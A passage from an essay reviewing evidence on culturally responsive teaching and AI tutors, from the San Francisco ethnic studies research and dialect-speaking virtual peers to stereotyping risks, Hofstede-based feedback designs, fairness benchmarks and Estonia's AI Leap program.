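| Attendance | +5.6 percentage points | +21 percentage points |
| GPA | +0.39 | +1.4 |
| Credits earned | +6.3 | +23 (about four courses) |

The GPA and credit figures leave out physical education and all social studies courses, including ethnic studies, so generous grading in the course can't explain the gains. Dee and Penner also found no jump at the same cutoff in high schools that did not offer the course, so the improvement probably didn't come from other help schools gave students flagged as at risk.

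The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is less certain. Only about 110 students, 8 percent of the sample, had a GPA below 2.0, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of assignment on GPA runs from about 0.13 to 0.65. The attendance figure is also hard to take literally. Attendance cannot exceed 100 percent, so a 21-point gain means these students would otherwise have averaged below 79 percent. Yet Dee and Penner had excluded anyone whose eighth-grade attendance was below 87.5 percent. They suggest part of the gain came from students who would otherwise have dropped out.

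The study also can't isolate the effect of cultural content. The course combined that content with a particular way of teaching, which Dee and Penner say "cannot be disentangled from the content". Its teachers had spent years developing the lessons together, with help from university specialists. The course may also have protected students against stereotype threat, the anxiety of being judged through a negative stereotype, which can lower performance. Short exercises that address this anxiety have sometimes raised grades without any change to the curriculum.

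Assignment to the course raised grades by 0.46 points in mathematics and 0.43 in science, but by a statistically insignificant 0.20 in English, although English has more in common with ethnic studies. This pattern suggests that the benefit came from something broader than familiar content. Perhaps the course made students more willing to come to school and do the work. That would be valuable, but it would not mean that students learn more from a mathematics problem when it is about fishing. The researchers also had no test scores, because California was changing its state tests at the time.

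### The same course across the district

San Francisco later expanded the course, which allowed a much larger study. *Cultural Relevance at Scale* (Bisht, Bonilla and colleagues, 2026) followed 24,246 students from sixth to twelfth grade, including 4,615 who took ethnic studies in high school. Its difference-in-differences design compares how each student's results changed after taking the course with how other students' results changed over the same grades.

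Taking the course raised GPA by 0.17 points, or 0.24 standard deviations, and cut the share of students who got a D or F in any course by 5.6 percentage points. The gains were again larger in mathematics (0.27) and science (0.20) than in English (0.15). Bisht and colleagues also found that grades did not improve for students who had an ethnic studies teacher for some other subject, so the effect doesn't seem to come simply from having better teachers.

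A gain of 0.17 is about an eighth of the pilot's 1.4. These are the figures to compare because both are effects of taking the course. Bisht and colleagues say their result is closer to the pilot's effect of assignment, which they give as 0.27, though it is 0.39 in the pilot's paper. The stronger students in the larger study don't fully explain the smaller gain, since those who started with a GPA below 2.0 also gained 0.17. The pilot's estimate was probably too high, or the pilot had advantages that the district couldn't reproduce everywhere.

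This design has a weakness that the pilot's did not, because students or their counselors chose the course. Students who took it in ninth grade had falling grades in middle school. Bisht and colleagues think this makes their estimate too low, because the decline might have continued. But some of these students might have recovered without the course. When the researchers reweighted the comparison group so that its earlier grades had declined similarly, the estimated gain for ninth graders fell from nearly 0.25 to about 0.2.

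GPAs rose for every racial and ethnic group, by 0.25 points for Latine students, 0.23 for Black students, 0.19 for White students and 0.12 for Asian students. A course about communities of color therefore helped White students too. This fits the view that questioning inequality benefits everyone, but it is harder to explain if the benefit comes mainly from matching material to each student's background.

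### How strong the wider evidence is

Few other programs have been tested as carefully. New America's *Culturally Responsive Teaching* (2018) summarizes a review by Bottiani and colleagues of 179 empirical studies from 1998 to 2014. Only ten measured the effects of a program for educators, eight looking at effects on the educators and two at effects on students. None of the ten could show that the program caused a change, and none met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's inventory of tested programs. The review ended too early to include the San Francisco studies.

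Education Week's *Culturally Responsive Teaching Is Promising* (2020) found only two adequate studies of programs that try to change how teachers teach or manage their classrooms. Evidence for separate courses was stronger. In Oakland, for example, Dee and Penner found that a program for African American boys reduced their one-year dropout rate by 43 percent. But AI lesson writers and tutors mostly change how schools teach existing subjects, where there is the least evidence.

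Some evidence from test results exists, but it is hard to interpret. Dee and Penner cite a 2012 randomized trial by Kisker and colleagues that found a culturally relevant mathematics curriculum improved the performance of Alaska Native second graders. The curriculum also helped students who were not Alaska Native, and it came with teacher training, so it may have been better in general. In Tucson, Arizona, one analysis linked Mexican American studies courses to higher pass rates on state exams among students who had initially failed those exams. The state education department had earlier found no improvement in test scores. Students in Tucson chose whether to enroll, so neither analysis can establish what effect the courses had.

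The evidence is weak, but it does not show that the approach fails. Most of the studies that Bottiani and colleagues reviewed did not measure a program's effects on students, so they could not have found a benefit even if there was one.

### A virtual classmate who speaks the child's dialect

Software makes it easier to change one thing at a time. Finkelstein's *Investigating the Impact of Designing and Implementing Culturally Aligned Technological Systems* describes an experiment published with colleagues in 2013. Third graders who spoke African American English worked on science with a virtual peer, a computer character that acts as another child. The character used one of three patterns of dialect, and the children did best when it used African American English throughout. Their scientific reasoning was about two standard deviations better on average when they heard a science example in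 that dialect rather than in standard English.

The science in the examples was identical, so this experiment isolates the effect of dialect much better than the San Francisco studies isolate the effect of cultural content. But an effect of two standard deviations is extraordinarily large. If scores followed a bell curve, the average child who heard African American English would outscore about 98 percent of those who heard standard English. Bisht and colleagues note that average effects in education research are typically below 0.10 standard deviations.

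One explanation is that the experiment measured how well children reasoned aloud just after hearing an example. A child who hears a classmate use a familiar dialect may feel free to explain things in the same way, and so show what they already know. That would still matter, because a teacher who underestimates what a child knows may set work that is too easy, but it would not show that the dialect taught the child more science. A test on a new topic several weeks later could help to show whether the children had learned more or had only revealed more of what they knew. Finkelstein later began a six-week study with a virtual peer called Alex, who either always spoke standard English or switched between dialects according to the situation. It looked at children's science, confidence and attitudes to language.

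Teachers told the researchers that they would be very uncomfortable using such a system, even if it helped students learn. Finkelstein attributes this partly to teachers' lack of training in how dialects work and partly to their fear of causing offense and losing their jobs. The Hechinger Report describes similar resistance among both Black and White educators. An adaptation that raises performance in an experiment can therefore have no effect in schools if teachers don't use it.

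Finkelstein mentions a German study in which adults found a virtual character more likable when it spoke a nonstandard dialect. A company could truthfully advertise that result, but it doesn't show that anyone learned more.

### Algebra problems about students' interests

Candace Walkington, an education researcher now at Southern Methodist University, has spent more than a decade studying a related kind of adaptation, which matches the setting of a mathematics problem to a student's interests. According to EdSurge's *Can Interest-Based Personalization Deliver Better Learning Outcomes?* (2013), students know a lot about the things they care about and may be able to use that knowledge to make sense of abstract ideas. For instance, someone who follows basketball already knows that a player's total points depend on the number of games and the points per game, and $y = 22x$ puts that knowledge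 into symbols for a player who averages 22 points per game.

*Using Adaptive Learning Technologies to Personalize Instruction* (Walkington and Sherman, 2012) reports an experiment with 145 Algebra I students, some of whom received problems matched to their interests. *Using Adaptive Learning Technologies to Personalize Instruction to Student Interests* (Walkington, 2013) reports that students who had received matched problems still did better after they went back to ordinary ones. They wrote equations for increasingly complex story problems more accurately and efficiently than students who had never had matched problems.

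This is better evidence of learning than a high score on the matched problems. A student might solve a basketball problem only because basketball makes the question easier to understand. If the advantage remains on problems that don't involve basketball, the student has probably learned something about writing equations. The boat problem could work the same way, by letting children practice with a relationship they already understand before they meet it in an unfamiliar setting.

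But children who share a culture can have different interests. Two children in Kakdwip may share a language, a religion and a family trade, while one loves cricket and the other hates it. Walkington's findings support adapting problems to what individual students know and care about, which the software can find out by asking them, but give much less support to choosing problems by ethnicity or nationality. In a review of research on personalized learning, Bernacki and colleagues point out that researchers define the term in different ways and often test designs with several parts, which makes it hard to tell what caused an effect.

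### Teachers adapting lessons with AI

Language models can produce such adaptations with far less work than the earlier tools required. In *LLMs to Support K-12 Teachers in Culturally Relevant Pedagogy*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested CulturAIEd, a tool built on GPT-4o mini. The teacher enters information about the class, and the tool suggests simple and more ambitious changes to a lesson. It also scores the lesson on a rubric and answers questions in a chat.

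Four teachers, three from North America and one from East Asia, tried CulturAIEd in online sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. They adapted lessons about AI, first without guidance, then with a checklist of culturally responsive practices, and finally with the tool. Before the session, they rated their confidence in spotting opportunities for cultural responsiveness between 3 and 5 out of 5. Afterward, all four rated it 5. Three strongly agreed that the tool saved time and gave them new ideas.

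These results are about teacher confidence, the outcome furthest from tested learning, and they are hard to interpret even as a measure of confidence. Every teacher used CulturAIEd last, after practicing with the checklist, and there was no control group, so the practice alone might explain the change. The starting scores are also unclear. A poster by Wang and colleagues gives them as 3 to 4, but if one teacher really started at 5, that teacher could not have improved on this question.

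Teachers' confidence can also rise for the wrong reason. Before using the tool, one teacher admitted making assumptions about what would connect with students. Another said that getting to know students takes time and means looking beyond skin color. If software turns a short description of a class into a polished lesson, teachers may feel more confident because they no longer notice that they are relying on assumptions. Wang and colleagues call their results promising trends rather than conclusive evidence, and list testing the lessons with students as a next step.

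Walkington's more recent work involved real classes. In *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*, Aniefuna describes a 2026 study of seven middle school mathematics teachers, with 521 students between them, who used ChatGPT to personalize problems. The teachers kept control of what went into their lessons, and sometimes used the chatbot to catch up on youth culture, asking it, for example, which streamers were popular and whether children still liked Takis, a brand of spicy chips.

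For a lesson on circles, radius and diameter, the AI suggested Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks. Players can build only rough circles from these blocks. The distance from a square's center to its edge varies, so the example could confuse students about radius and diameter. The AI had chosen something many students like without checking whether it fitted the mathematics. Minecraft would have suited a lesson on arrays or fractions.

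The students weren't always impressed by suggestions that did fit. A problem about video games in general interested them less than one about a particular game or character. Teachers also had to spend extra time correcting and adapting what the AI wrote. Walkington's team now wants to design AI models with students, so that the references "aren't cringe". That might well make students like the problems more, but the team would still need to test whether the students learned more mathematics, as Walkington did in the algebra research.

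### A trial that would isolate the effect

A decisive trial would give students the same AI tutor, the same mathematics and the same amount of time, and assign only the adaptation at random. In the fishing towns around Kakdwip, the tutor could teach fractions of a remainder, in Bengali, with one of four sets of problems:

- **Unadapted:** brownies and bake sales.
- **Surface-adapted:** the same problems with local names, sweets and rupees.
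- **Built on local knowledge:** problems about sharing a boat's catch, based on what parents have explained.
- **Built on another community's knowledge:** equally detailed problems about, say, how tea pickers in the north of the state earn their pay.

The boat problems might work better only because they are more carefully written, and the tea problems test for this. If children in a fishing town learned as much from the tea problems, cultural fit would not explain why the boat problems worked better. Teachers who don't know which children have which version should check that all four versions are equally difficult and use equally clear language.

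The students would take one test right after the lessons and another about six weeks later. Both should include boat problems, brownie problems and calculations with no story. If the students who practiced with boats did better only on boat problems, the adaptation would have helped them understand the question but not learn the method. If they also did better on the other problems six weeks later, that would be strong evidence of learning. The researchers should report enjoyment and engagement separately, because a version that students enjoy but don't learn from might still be worth using if it keeps them in school.

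Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs roughly

$$n=\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

students. An effect of 0.24, the size of the GPA gain across San Francisco, would take about 270 students per version. An effect of 0.10 would take about 1,570. A good test before the lessons would reduce these numbers. Assigning whole classes instead of individual children would increase them, because children in the same class tend to get similar results. But whole classes would be necessary for the version in which students debate how to share the catch.

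No single town has enough fifth graders for this study, so researchers would need to work in many towns, where families make their living in different ways. Because the boat problem wouldn't suit every town, they would be testing a procedure in which someone asks local families what they know and gives the answers to the AI. Testing that procedure would be more useful to a school system than testing one worksheet.

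The researchers should choose the subgroups before the trial starts, and base them on what could plausibly change the effect, such as whether a child's family fishes and how well the child already does in mathematics. Detecting a difference between the effects in two subgroups of equal size takes about four times as many students as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Smaller samples can easily mislead. In the San Francisco pilot, assignment to the course raised boys' GPAs by 0.40 points and girls' by 0.32. Only the result for boys was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the course helped boys more.

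The average for the adapted version should also include results from children who get a poorly adapted lesson, such as one that uses Minecraft to teach circles, because schools that buy the tutor will get such lessons too. The developers shouldn't change the underlying model during the trial.

Even if the effect on test scores were clear, people could still disagree about whether adapted teaching is worthwhile. If the adapted lessons left scores unchanged, that would count against Gay's claim about learning. But by Paris's standard, a tutor that taught fractions as well as the ordinary version and also helped sustain students' culture would be an improvement.

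## When adaptation becomes stereotyping

To help sustain a student's culture, a tutor needs some idea of what that culture is. Often it has only a label, such as "Hispanic" or "English learner", and the audits found that models can turn such a label into advice about family duties or spelling. This suggests an argument against culturally responsive AI in general:

1. Culturally responsive teaching treats students differently according to their cultures.
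2. An AI system often knows nothing about a student's culture except a group label.
3. A system that adapts its response to the label alone attributes the group's supposed traits to the student.
4. Attributing a group's traits to people merely because they belong to it is stereotyping.

An AI system designed to be culturally responsive will therefore often stereotype its students. Better models wouldn't necessarily help, because a model with more information about every ethnic group would have more traits to attribute to individual students.

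### How far the argument holds

Responsive teaching often varies more between classes than within them. Every child in the Kakdwip class gets the boat problem, and Patricia Hilliard taught her whole class through rap lyrics. A school system could go further and give every student the same lesson, but that lesson would still reflect a particular culture. The brownie problem, for example, treats the dominant group's practices as the norm. Gutiérrez and Rogoff (2003), in *Cultural Ways of Learning*, point out that educators often end up doing this when they rule out discussion of cultural differences.

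Many prompts give an AI system only a label for the student, partly because a label is one word long and already in the school's records. Designers can change this by letting a teacher type in what parents have explained, or by having the tutor ask the student a question.

Most of the dispute is about the step from the label to the trait. A defender of adaptation can reply that a label is evidence, and that there is nothing wrong with making a reasonable guess from evidence. How reasonable the guess is depends on the label. In the reanalysis of Hofstede's data described earlier, nationality accounted for about 2 to 4 percent of the differences in individuals' values. Suppose equal numbers of students come from two countries, scores in each country follow bell curves of the same width, and nationality accounts for a share $s$ of the variation. If we pick one student at random from each country,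 the chance that the one from the higher-scoring country has the higher score is

$$P=\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2s}{1-s}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. This comes to 58 percent if $s$ is 0.02 and 61 percent if it is 0.04, when tossing a coin would give 50. Two countries at opposite ends of the scale would differ more, but a tutor that set its manner by nationality would still misjudge a great many students. A correct label for a student's first language is much better evidence, at least about which language the student can speak.

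Group membership can also matter whatever the individual is like. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an American clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads. The store may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but the law requires it to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. An AI tutor helping with a civics assignment would be wrong to treat the two alike, and it can explain the difference without assuming what a particular Muslim student believes.

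The argument is therefore too general, but it applies to a very common case. A system that infers from a label what a student knows, likes or can do, and never checks, is stereotyping even if the guess is right.

### Traits and practices

Gutiérrez and Rogoff were writing about human teachers and a theory developed with good intentions. Research on "cultural learning styles" began in the United States at the end of the 1960s, to describe minority students as different instead of deficient. Schools then used the styles to prescribe how to teach. Some studies recommended seating arrangements and times of day for teaching students of particular ethnic groups.

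Gutiérrez and Rogoff object to treating culture as a trait that every member of a group has. In a study they use as an illustration, children watched an activity. Those who had recently immigrated from rural Mexican communities more often observed closely without pressing adults to explain, compared with children whose families had come from Europe generations before. On the trait view, Mexican children have a "visual" style, so a tutor should give them more diagrams. Gutiérrez and Rogoff instead consider the children's past experience. The rural communities often included children in adults' work, where they could learn by watching. European American communities tended to keep children out of adult activities, so it makes sense that their children asked for explanations.

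The two accounts lead to different predictions. If the habit comes from taking part in adults' work, a child of Mexican descent who grew up without that experience may lack it, and a child of any ancestry who grew up helping on a fishing boat may have it. Gutiérrez and Rogoff call what people learn this way a repertoire of practice. People can add to a repertoire, so a teacher's job is to help students use both familiar and new approaches and judge which one suits the situation. A tutor that only matched a student's supposed style would not help the student learn new approaches or choose between them.

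Essentialism treats a group's culture as a fixed set of traits that every member has. Schools can use it to justify giving some students less, even when the trait sounds like a compliment. Gutiérrez and Rogoff quote a teacher from a 1988 study who had Hispanic students share textbooks while others got their own: "Hispanics are cooperative children. They don't mind sharing things."

They still consider ethnicity, race and language relevant, because these affect which practices people get the chance to take part in. They advise a teacher who knows little about a class to treat the group label as the source of a hypothesis. For example, the education researcher Carol Lee taught African American students to analyze literature by drawing on "signifying", a ritualized exchange of clever insults that relies on figurative language. A new teacher in a similar neighborhood might hope to do the same,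 but would first have to learn what signifying involves and find out whether their own students do it.

This is the best reply to the argument against adaptation, because it gives the label a use other than stereotyping. But Gutiérrez and Rogoff admit that researchers who share their approach had not yet worked out how to describe what members of a community have in common, and a designer still has to decide which hypotheses are worth a student's time. They also recommend that researchers report findings in the past tense, as things that certain children did in a certain situation, and software could easily do the same. A stored profile could read "In March she explained how a boat's crew divides its money" instead of "Prefers practical examples from fishing", which is a theory about her.

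### Celebration instead of teaching

Schools may not notice the harm in cheerful stereotypes. Sleeter (2011), in *An agenda to strengthen culturally responsive pedagogy*, describes four ways educators oversimplify culturally responsive pedagogy. They celebrate cultures without changing what students learn, reduce the approach to a series of steps, assume a group's members all share fixed traits, or discuss culture when the problem is poverty or racism.

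Sleeter objects to cultural celebrations only when they replace academic teaching. In an evaluation of a New Zealand program for Maori students, Sleeter and colleagues found that many teachers' academic expectations had risen. But quite a few teachers still had vague expectations, and several had "added in" culture by, for example, using Maori words for the days of the week. Sleeter also describes a university teacher who accidentally attended the same workshop twice. The first time, the teacher had heard only a recommendation to celebrate culture, although Sleeter had explicitly connected culture with academic learning. This evidence is partly anecdotal, and Sleeter acknowledges that research linking culturally responsive teaching to achievement is thin. It is relevant to AI because celebration is the easiest kind of adaptation for a school to get from a language model, which can produce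 a festival worksheet in seconds.

Knowing a group's heritage well doesn't prevent stereotyping either. Sleeter describes a high school in Oakland, California, that served mainly Black students from low-income families. African American educators there wanted to prepare the students for university, and prominent African American scholars persuaded them to build the curriculum around themes in African philosophy and knowledge. The students rejected it. They were concerned with practical matters such as housing and jobs, and their identity came from urban youth culture and local experience of racism and poverty. Everyone who designed the reform shared the students' racial label, but they were still misled by relying on it. An expert reviewer might well have rated the lessons highly for cultural content.

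Sleeter contrasts this with case studies of excellent mathematics teachers of Black and Latino students. These teachers got to know their students first, then shaped their teaching around what they learned.

### Tutors fitted to national scores

Some designers of AI tutors still take the trait view literally. *AI-Agents for Culturally Diverse Online Higher Education Environments* proposes that tutors match students' cultural expectations of authority, trust and collaboration. As evidence that culture matters, it cites research on how uncertainty avoidance and collectivism shape national AI strategies, but that research doesn't show how a tutor should speak to an individual student.

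Sidi-Ali, Masthoff and colleagues make a more detailed proposal in *Adapting Performance And Emotional Support Feedback To Cultural Differences*. They wanted to develop an algorithm that would adjust a tutor's feedback to Hofstede's dimensions, so they studied how people would adjust it. They wrote short stories about learners. In one, John grew up in a society that taught him never to question his parents' authority, which represents high power distance. In another, he learned that his opinion counted as much as theirs. Small groups of students from several countries then agreed on feedback for each learner at each of four test scores.

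A Chinese group told the learner from the less hierarchical society that his performance was "substantially above" expectations when he scored 95 percent, but told the learner from the more hierarchical society that he was "meeting" them with the same score. The group explained that 95 is an average score in China. That is a fact about how Chinese schools grade, not about respect for authority, and a tutor could address it by explaining what 95 means in this course. A Dutch group was also harsher toward the learner from the more hierarchical society, reasoning that his culture was more authoritarian. A group from northern Nigeria, which Hofstede's scores class as hierarchical, gave both learners identical feedback at every score.

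The researchers then asked 150 people in the United States to respond to a learner who had scored 55 percent on a test with a pass mark of 50. Each person read one of six stories, giving 25 responses per story. When the learner came from a society that dislikes uncertainty, 44 percent described the performance as below expectations to some degree, and 64 percent offered no praise. When the society was comfortable with uncertainty, the figures were 8 percent and 32 percent. The harsher treatment of learners from hierarchical societies did not reappear.

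The participants took a little over three minutes on average, and only 7 percent of them were teachers. The statistical correction allowed for a quarter of the significant results to be false. Even a perfect replication would only measure what Americans think suits a stranger from a rule-bound society, which is close to the definition of a stereotype. An algorithm that learned from these answers would give different feedback to two students from different societies who both scored 55 percent.

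Sidi-Ali and colleagues recognize that this may seem unethical. They reply that their groups showed that people from some cultures expect a different kind of feedback. They add that the worry would ease if later studies found gains in motivation and performance, but they did not measure either. They planned to have teachers verify the adaptations before using them. Their reply is somewhat persuasive about tone, since a student used to blunt comments may distrust gushing ones. It is much less persuasive about the judgment itself, because students need to know whether a 55 is good enough.

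A student poster by Arciaga, in *Towards Culturally Responsive Educational AI*, presents the simplest form of the same idea, a chatbot whose tone, formality and role depend on four numbers for each country. Canada's numbers (0.39, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.48) would apply equally to a student in Toronto and one in an Inuit village. The chatbot is an early prototype built on a small model. In 72 test responses, it expressed some aspect of the assigned culture correctly 59.2 percent of the time but was factually accurate 38.9 percent of the time.

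Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, criticize systems that treat culture as a fixed label, and propose one that revises its estimate after every turn of a conversation. It starts with several countries' Hofstede profiles, weights each by how likely someone from that country would be to write the latest message, and averages them into $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_t$. It also estimates the person's style directly from the message, as $\hat{\mathbf{c}}_t$, and blends the two:

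$$\mathbf{c}_t=(1-\lambda)\,\bar{\mathbf{c}}_t+\lambda\,\hat{\mathbf{c}}_t$$

This is an improvement because what the person writes can outweigh a first guess. The system raised a small Qwen model's overall score from 3.56 to 3.80 in tests on social conversations, none of which involved tutoring. But it also has a memory and a planner, so the national profiles may not have caused the gain. If a girl in Kakdwip writes that she would rather solve the problem her own way, the system still shifts its estimate toward countries such as the United States, although her preference doesn't make her any more American. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would remove the countries and leave only her own way of writing, and it isn't obvious what a tutor would lose.

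### Opposite verdicts on the same reply

Tests of equal treatment and rubrics for cultural responsiveness often disagree because only the tests compare replies to different students. A counterfactual audit penalizes the system for differences between the replies two students receive, while raters using a rubric see only one of those replies and credit it for connecting to that student's life.

Suppose two children make the same mistake, taking a third of the whole instead of a third of what is left. According to the tutor's profiles, one lives in Chicago and the other in a Bengali fishing town. The child in Chicago gets a hint about brownies that leads them to the remainder. The table shows three possible hints for the other child.

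| Hint for the child in the fishing town | What the child must work out | Audit that compares wording | Rubric item on local relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same hint about brownies | A third of the remainder | Passes | Fails |
| A hint about what is left after the boat's owner is paid | A third of the remainder | Fails | Passes |
| A question about half of a boat's catch, with the second step left out | Half of the total | Fails | Passes |

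The second hint is good teaching if the child knows about boats, and the third quietly lowers the standard. The two tests can't distinguish these hints, even when used together, because both hints get the same pair of results. An audit of the mathematics rather than the wording would catch the third hint, but it couldn't show whether the tutor had any reason to mention boats.

Equal treatment has been the usual standard for language models. Of 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. They wrote eight benchmarks of their own, with 16,000 questions. Half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half call for treating them alike. If a model picks the right group on $A$ of the questions that call for a distinction, picks the wrong group on $B$, and treats the groups alike on $C$, its difference awareness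 is

$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C}$$

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0, and random guessing scores one third. A companion measure, contextual awareness, falls when the model draws distinctions where it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues found that some ways of reducing a model's bias, such as instructing it to correct itself morally, can make it worse at recognizing differences that matter. A company that adds "treat all students equally" to its tutor's prompt might remove some useful adaptation along with the stereotypes.

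They also separate questions of fact from questions of value. Whether a student's religion forbids a food is a question of fact, while whether a tutor should choose examples by religion is a question of value. For questions of value, a benchmark has to state the values behind its answer. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) tests ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on only the value questions, because a wrong answer to a factual question may show only that the model didn't know the fact.

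These benchmarks are of limited use for evaluating tutoring because each question names the groups and has a correct answer that depends on them. A model could answer all 16,000 correctly and still be unable to determine whether the child it is tutoring has ever been on a boat.

### Four checks

Judging whether a difference between two replies is warranted requires information that neither kind of test collects. Four questions would supply most of it:

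1. **Where did the information come from?** A student's own statement is the best source, followed by a teacher or parent who knows the student. A guess from a name or a national average is the worst. The developer can answer this by recording which line of the prompt or profile led to the adaptation.
2. **Does it help with this task?** A reviewer can take the cultural detail out and see whether the explanation gets any weaker. The rule for sharing a catch passes this test, and the name of a local sweet does not.
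3. **Is the intellectual demand the same?** The wording, language and setting may differ, but both students should have to do equally difficult reasoning and should hear about equally important weaknesses in their work.
4. **Can the student correct it?** The student should be able to see what the tutor has assumed and change it, and later replies should reflect the change. A tester can enter a correction and read the next ten replies.

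Source and relevance are matters of degree, and a tutor can take more risk with a passing example than with a year's lessons. Equally demanding work and the power to make corrections, both of which WestEd's guide recommends, should be firm requirements because a student who gets easier work may never find out.

Students can get different help and still do equally demanding work. A student who is new to English, for example, may need a shorter sentence or a translated word to understand the same problem. The work is equally demanding if, once the student understands the question, it takes as much thought to answer as it does for other students.

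### Four students

A boy in Kakdwip tells his writing tutor that his essay is late because his family was busy with Durga Puja, West Bengal's biggest festival, held each autumn. Because he brought up the festival, the tutor can reasonably ask whether he would like to write about it. If he does, the tutor should push him on detail and structure as hard as it would on any other subject. It should not also set his fractions problems at the festival, which would be the kind of celebration Sleeter criticizes. Nor should it record that he is a devout Hindu, since he said only that his family was busy, and people of other faiths join in too.

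A second student has only typed a name that suggests an ethnicity. Almost any adaptation here would be unjustified because the name is its only basis, and Gutiérrez and Rogoff warn against reading culture from a surname or country of birth. The risk extends beyond clumsy cultural references to the feedback itself. In a side experiment, *Marked Pedagogies* found that non-White names modestly raised the share of words typical of feedback to students with learning disabilities and to unmotivated students, though the effects were noisy. The tutor should spell the name correctly but not adapt to it. If the tutor has several good settings for a problem, it can offer them to everyone.

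In the third case, which is harder, a teacher notes that a student speaks Hindi at home, although the class works in Bengali. The teacher is a good but secondhand source, and the note may be out of date. The note is relevant when a word problem depends on a phrase the student may not know, so the tutor can offer a Hindi explanation beside the Bengali one. The danger is that the note could also change the tutor's other feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies*, the English-learner label shifted the models' comments from argument toward spelling and verbs. A tutor that did this would fail on equal demand even if every correction were accurate. The student also needs a way to decline the Hindi explanation, since many children read best in the language of their schooling, whatever they speak at home.

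The fourth student comes from a fishing family, has stopped eating fish, and tells the tutor she is sick of hearing about boats. She is the best source on her own preferences, so the tutor should stop choosing boats for her individual practice. A tutor that responded by reminding her of her community's proud traditions would be giving her background more weight than what she said. She can still take part if the whole class is debating how to divide a catch, and may have the most interesting things to say. The tutor also shouldn't infer that she has adopted some other culture, as a system built on national profiles might.

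Respecting her wishes can also conflict with another good principle. Ober and colleagues want families to share in decisions about materials, and her parents may have asked for those lessons. For private practice, her own wishes should probably come first. If she rejects the family's religion, a line in her profile that a parent can read could get her into serious trouble at home.

### Withholding labels, asking students and reviewing replies

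The simplest remedy is to give the system no labels. This is usually right for grading, because an essay's mark shouldn't depend on who wrote it. It works less well for tutoring, because it gives up much of the adaptation. Without the teacher's note, the student would lose the Hindi explanation, and a tutor with no information about the student will tend to fall back on its defaults, which are often American. Withholding labels also prevents only one kind of stereotyping, since the student's writing still contains clues to a first language.

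Asking students about themselves is better than relying on a label, but some questions work better than others. Sleeter met student teachers who considered themselves well prepared in culturally responsive teaching. They had learned about their students mainly through brief exercises that asked about hobbies and home life. Most had never visited the students' community, and one taught a lesson that was far too easy and had nothing to do with the students. A tutor that opens with "Tell me about your culture" is likely to do no better. "Do you know how a boat's crew divides its money?" is easier to answer and more useful, and if the student says no, the tutor has lost only a few seconds.

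Asking students about themselves also reduces their privacy. Children may not feel free to refuse a question from a tutor their school has assigned. Minority students may have to explain themselves more often than their classmates, which is itself unequal treatment. Several answers together can also identify a student. In a class of 30 with four Hindi speakers and three Christians, an unnamed record of a Hindi-speaking Christian may well point to one child. *AI-Agents for Culturally Diverse Online Higher Education Environments* proposes a long-term memory for "culturally relevant experiences" and concedes that it could expose sensitive data to breaches.

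Sidi-Ali and colleagues suggest a less intrusive method, in which students place themselves on a slider between two of the stories without naming an ethnicity. But this still produces a score for a trait, and a child's position between obeying and questioning parents is sensitive information to store. It would be safer for the tutor to ask only about the practice that a lesson needs, use the answer in that lesson, and then delete it unless the student chooses to keep it. The tutor would have to ask again next month, which some students would find annoying.

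The remaining option is for teachers to review what the AI writes. A teacher may know that the boy with the festival essay loves drawing, or that the Hindi speaker moved to the town at the age of two. But teachers have stereotypes too. *Marked Pedagogies* cites research showing that teachers, especially White teachers, tend to overpraise minority students and hold back criticism, the same pattern it reports in the models. A teacher with that habit would see nothing wrong with the AI's comments. Teachers who review one reply at a time also can't compare it with what the AI would write for a different student, which is the comparison that would reveal the problem.

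Software could provide that comparison. For each essay in a sample, it could show the teacher two sets of comments in random order, one written with the student's profile and one without it. The teacher would choose the more useful set without knowing which was which. If the teacher kept choosing the comments written without the profile, or if those written with it kept leaving out the weakness in the argument, the teacher would have good reason to turn the profile off. This would double the cost of generating comments for those essays and take a few minutes of the teacher's time for each one, so it could only be a spot check.

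## Adapting to a country or community, and who is left out

A designer can avoid guessing about individual students by adapting an AI system once for a whole country. Every student then gets the same language, curriculum and examples. But a country contains many cultures, so someone has to decide which ones the system will suit. If India's government ordered a tutor that taught in Hindi and set its problems in Delhi, the tutor would suit hundreds of millions of people, but the children in Kakdwip would get lessons in a language that most of them don't speak at home.

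Recent migrants can have even more trouble, since they may know neither the language nor the places in the examples. A national system can also leave out dissenters, such as families who dispute the official account of a war. National textbooks have these problems too, but anyone can read a textbook and object to it. An AI tutor writes a different answer for each student, so a slant is harder for outsiders to find.

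### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia was one of the first countries to adapt a commercial chatbot for schools nationwide. The government launched AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) in February 2025 in partnership with private companies. According to TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation that runs the program, 154 of the country's 156 upper secondary schools joined in the first year. Students got the program's learning app in January 2026, after parliament changed the law to let schools use AI in teaching.

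The app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's education version of ChatGPT. Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for public servants, describes the main changes. Ordinary ChatGPT will write an essay about Greek gods on request, but the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for its behavior, such as asking students to explain their reasoning, and the developers keep testing the app against them. The app gives short answers and replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. It also directs students who seem to be in trouble to Estonian support services. Thian's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that Ivo Visak, the foundation's chief executive, wants AI companies to give students the local emergency number, 112, instead of 911.

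Most of these changes concern the app's language and teaching method. Any country might want an app that asks questions before answering, so that change isn't specific to Estonia. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), the Estonian pilot also incorporates local curricula. But Visak's slides list Estonian curricula among the improvements planned for the 2026–27 school year, so that part of the adaptation was evidently incomplete.

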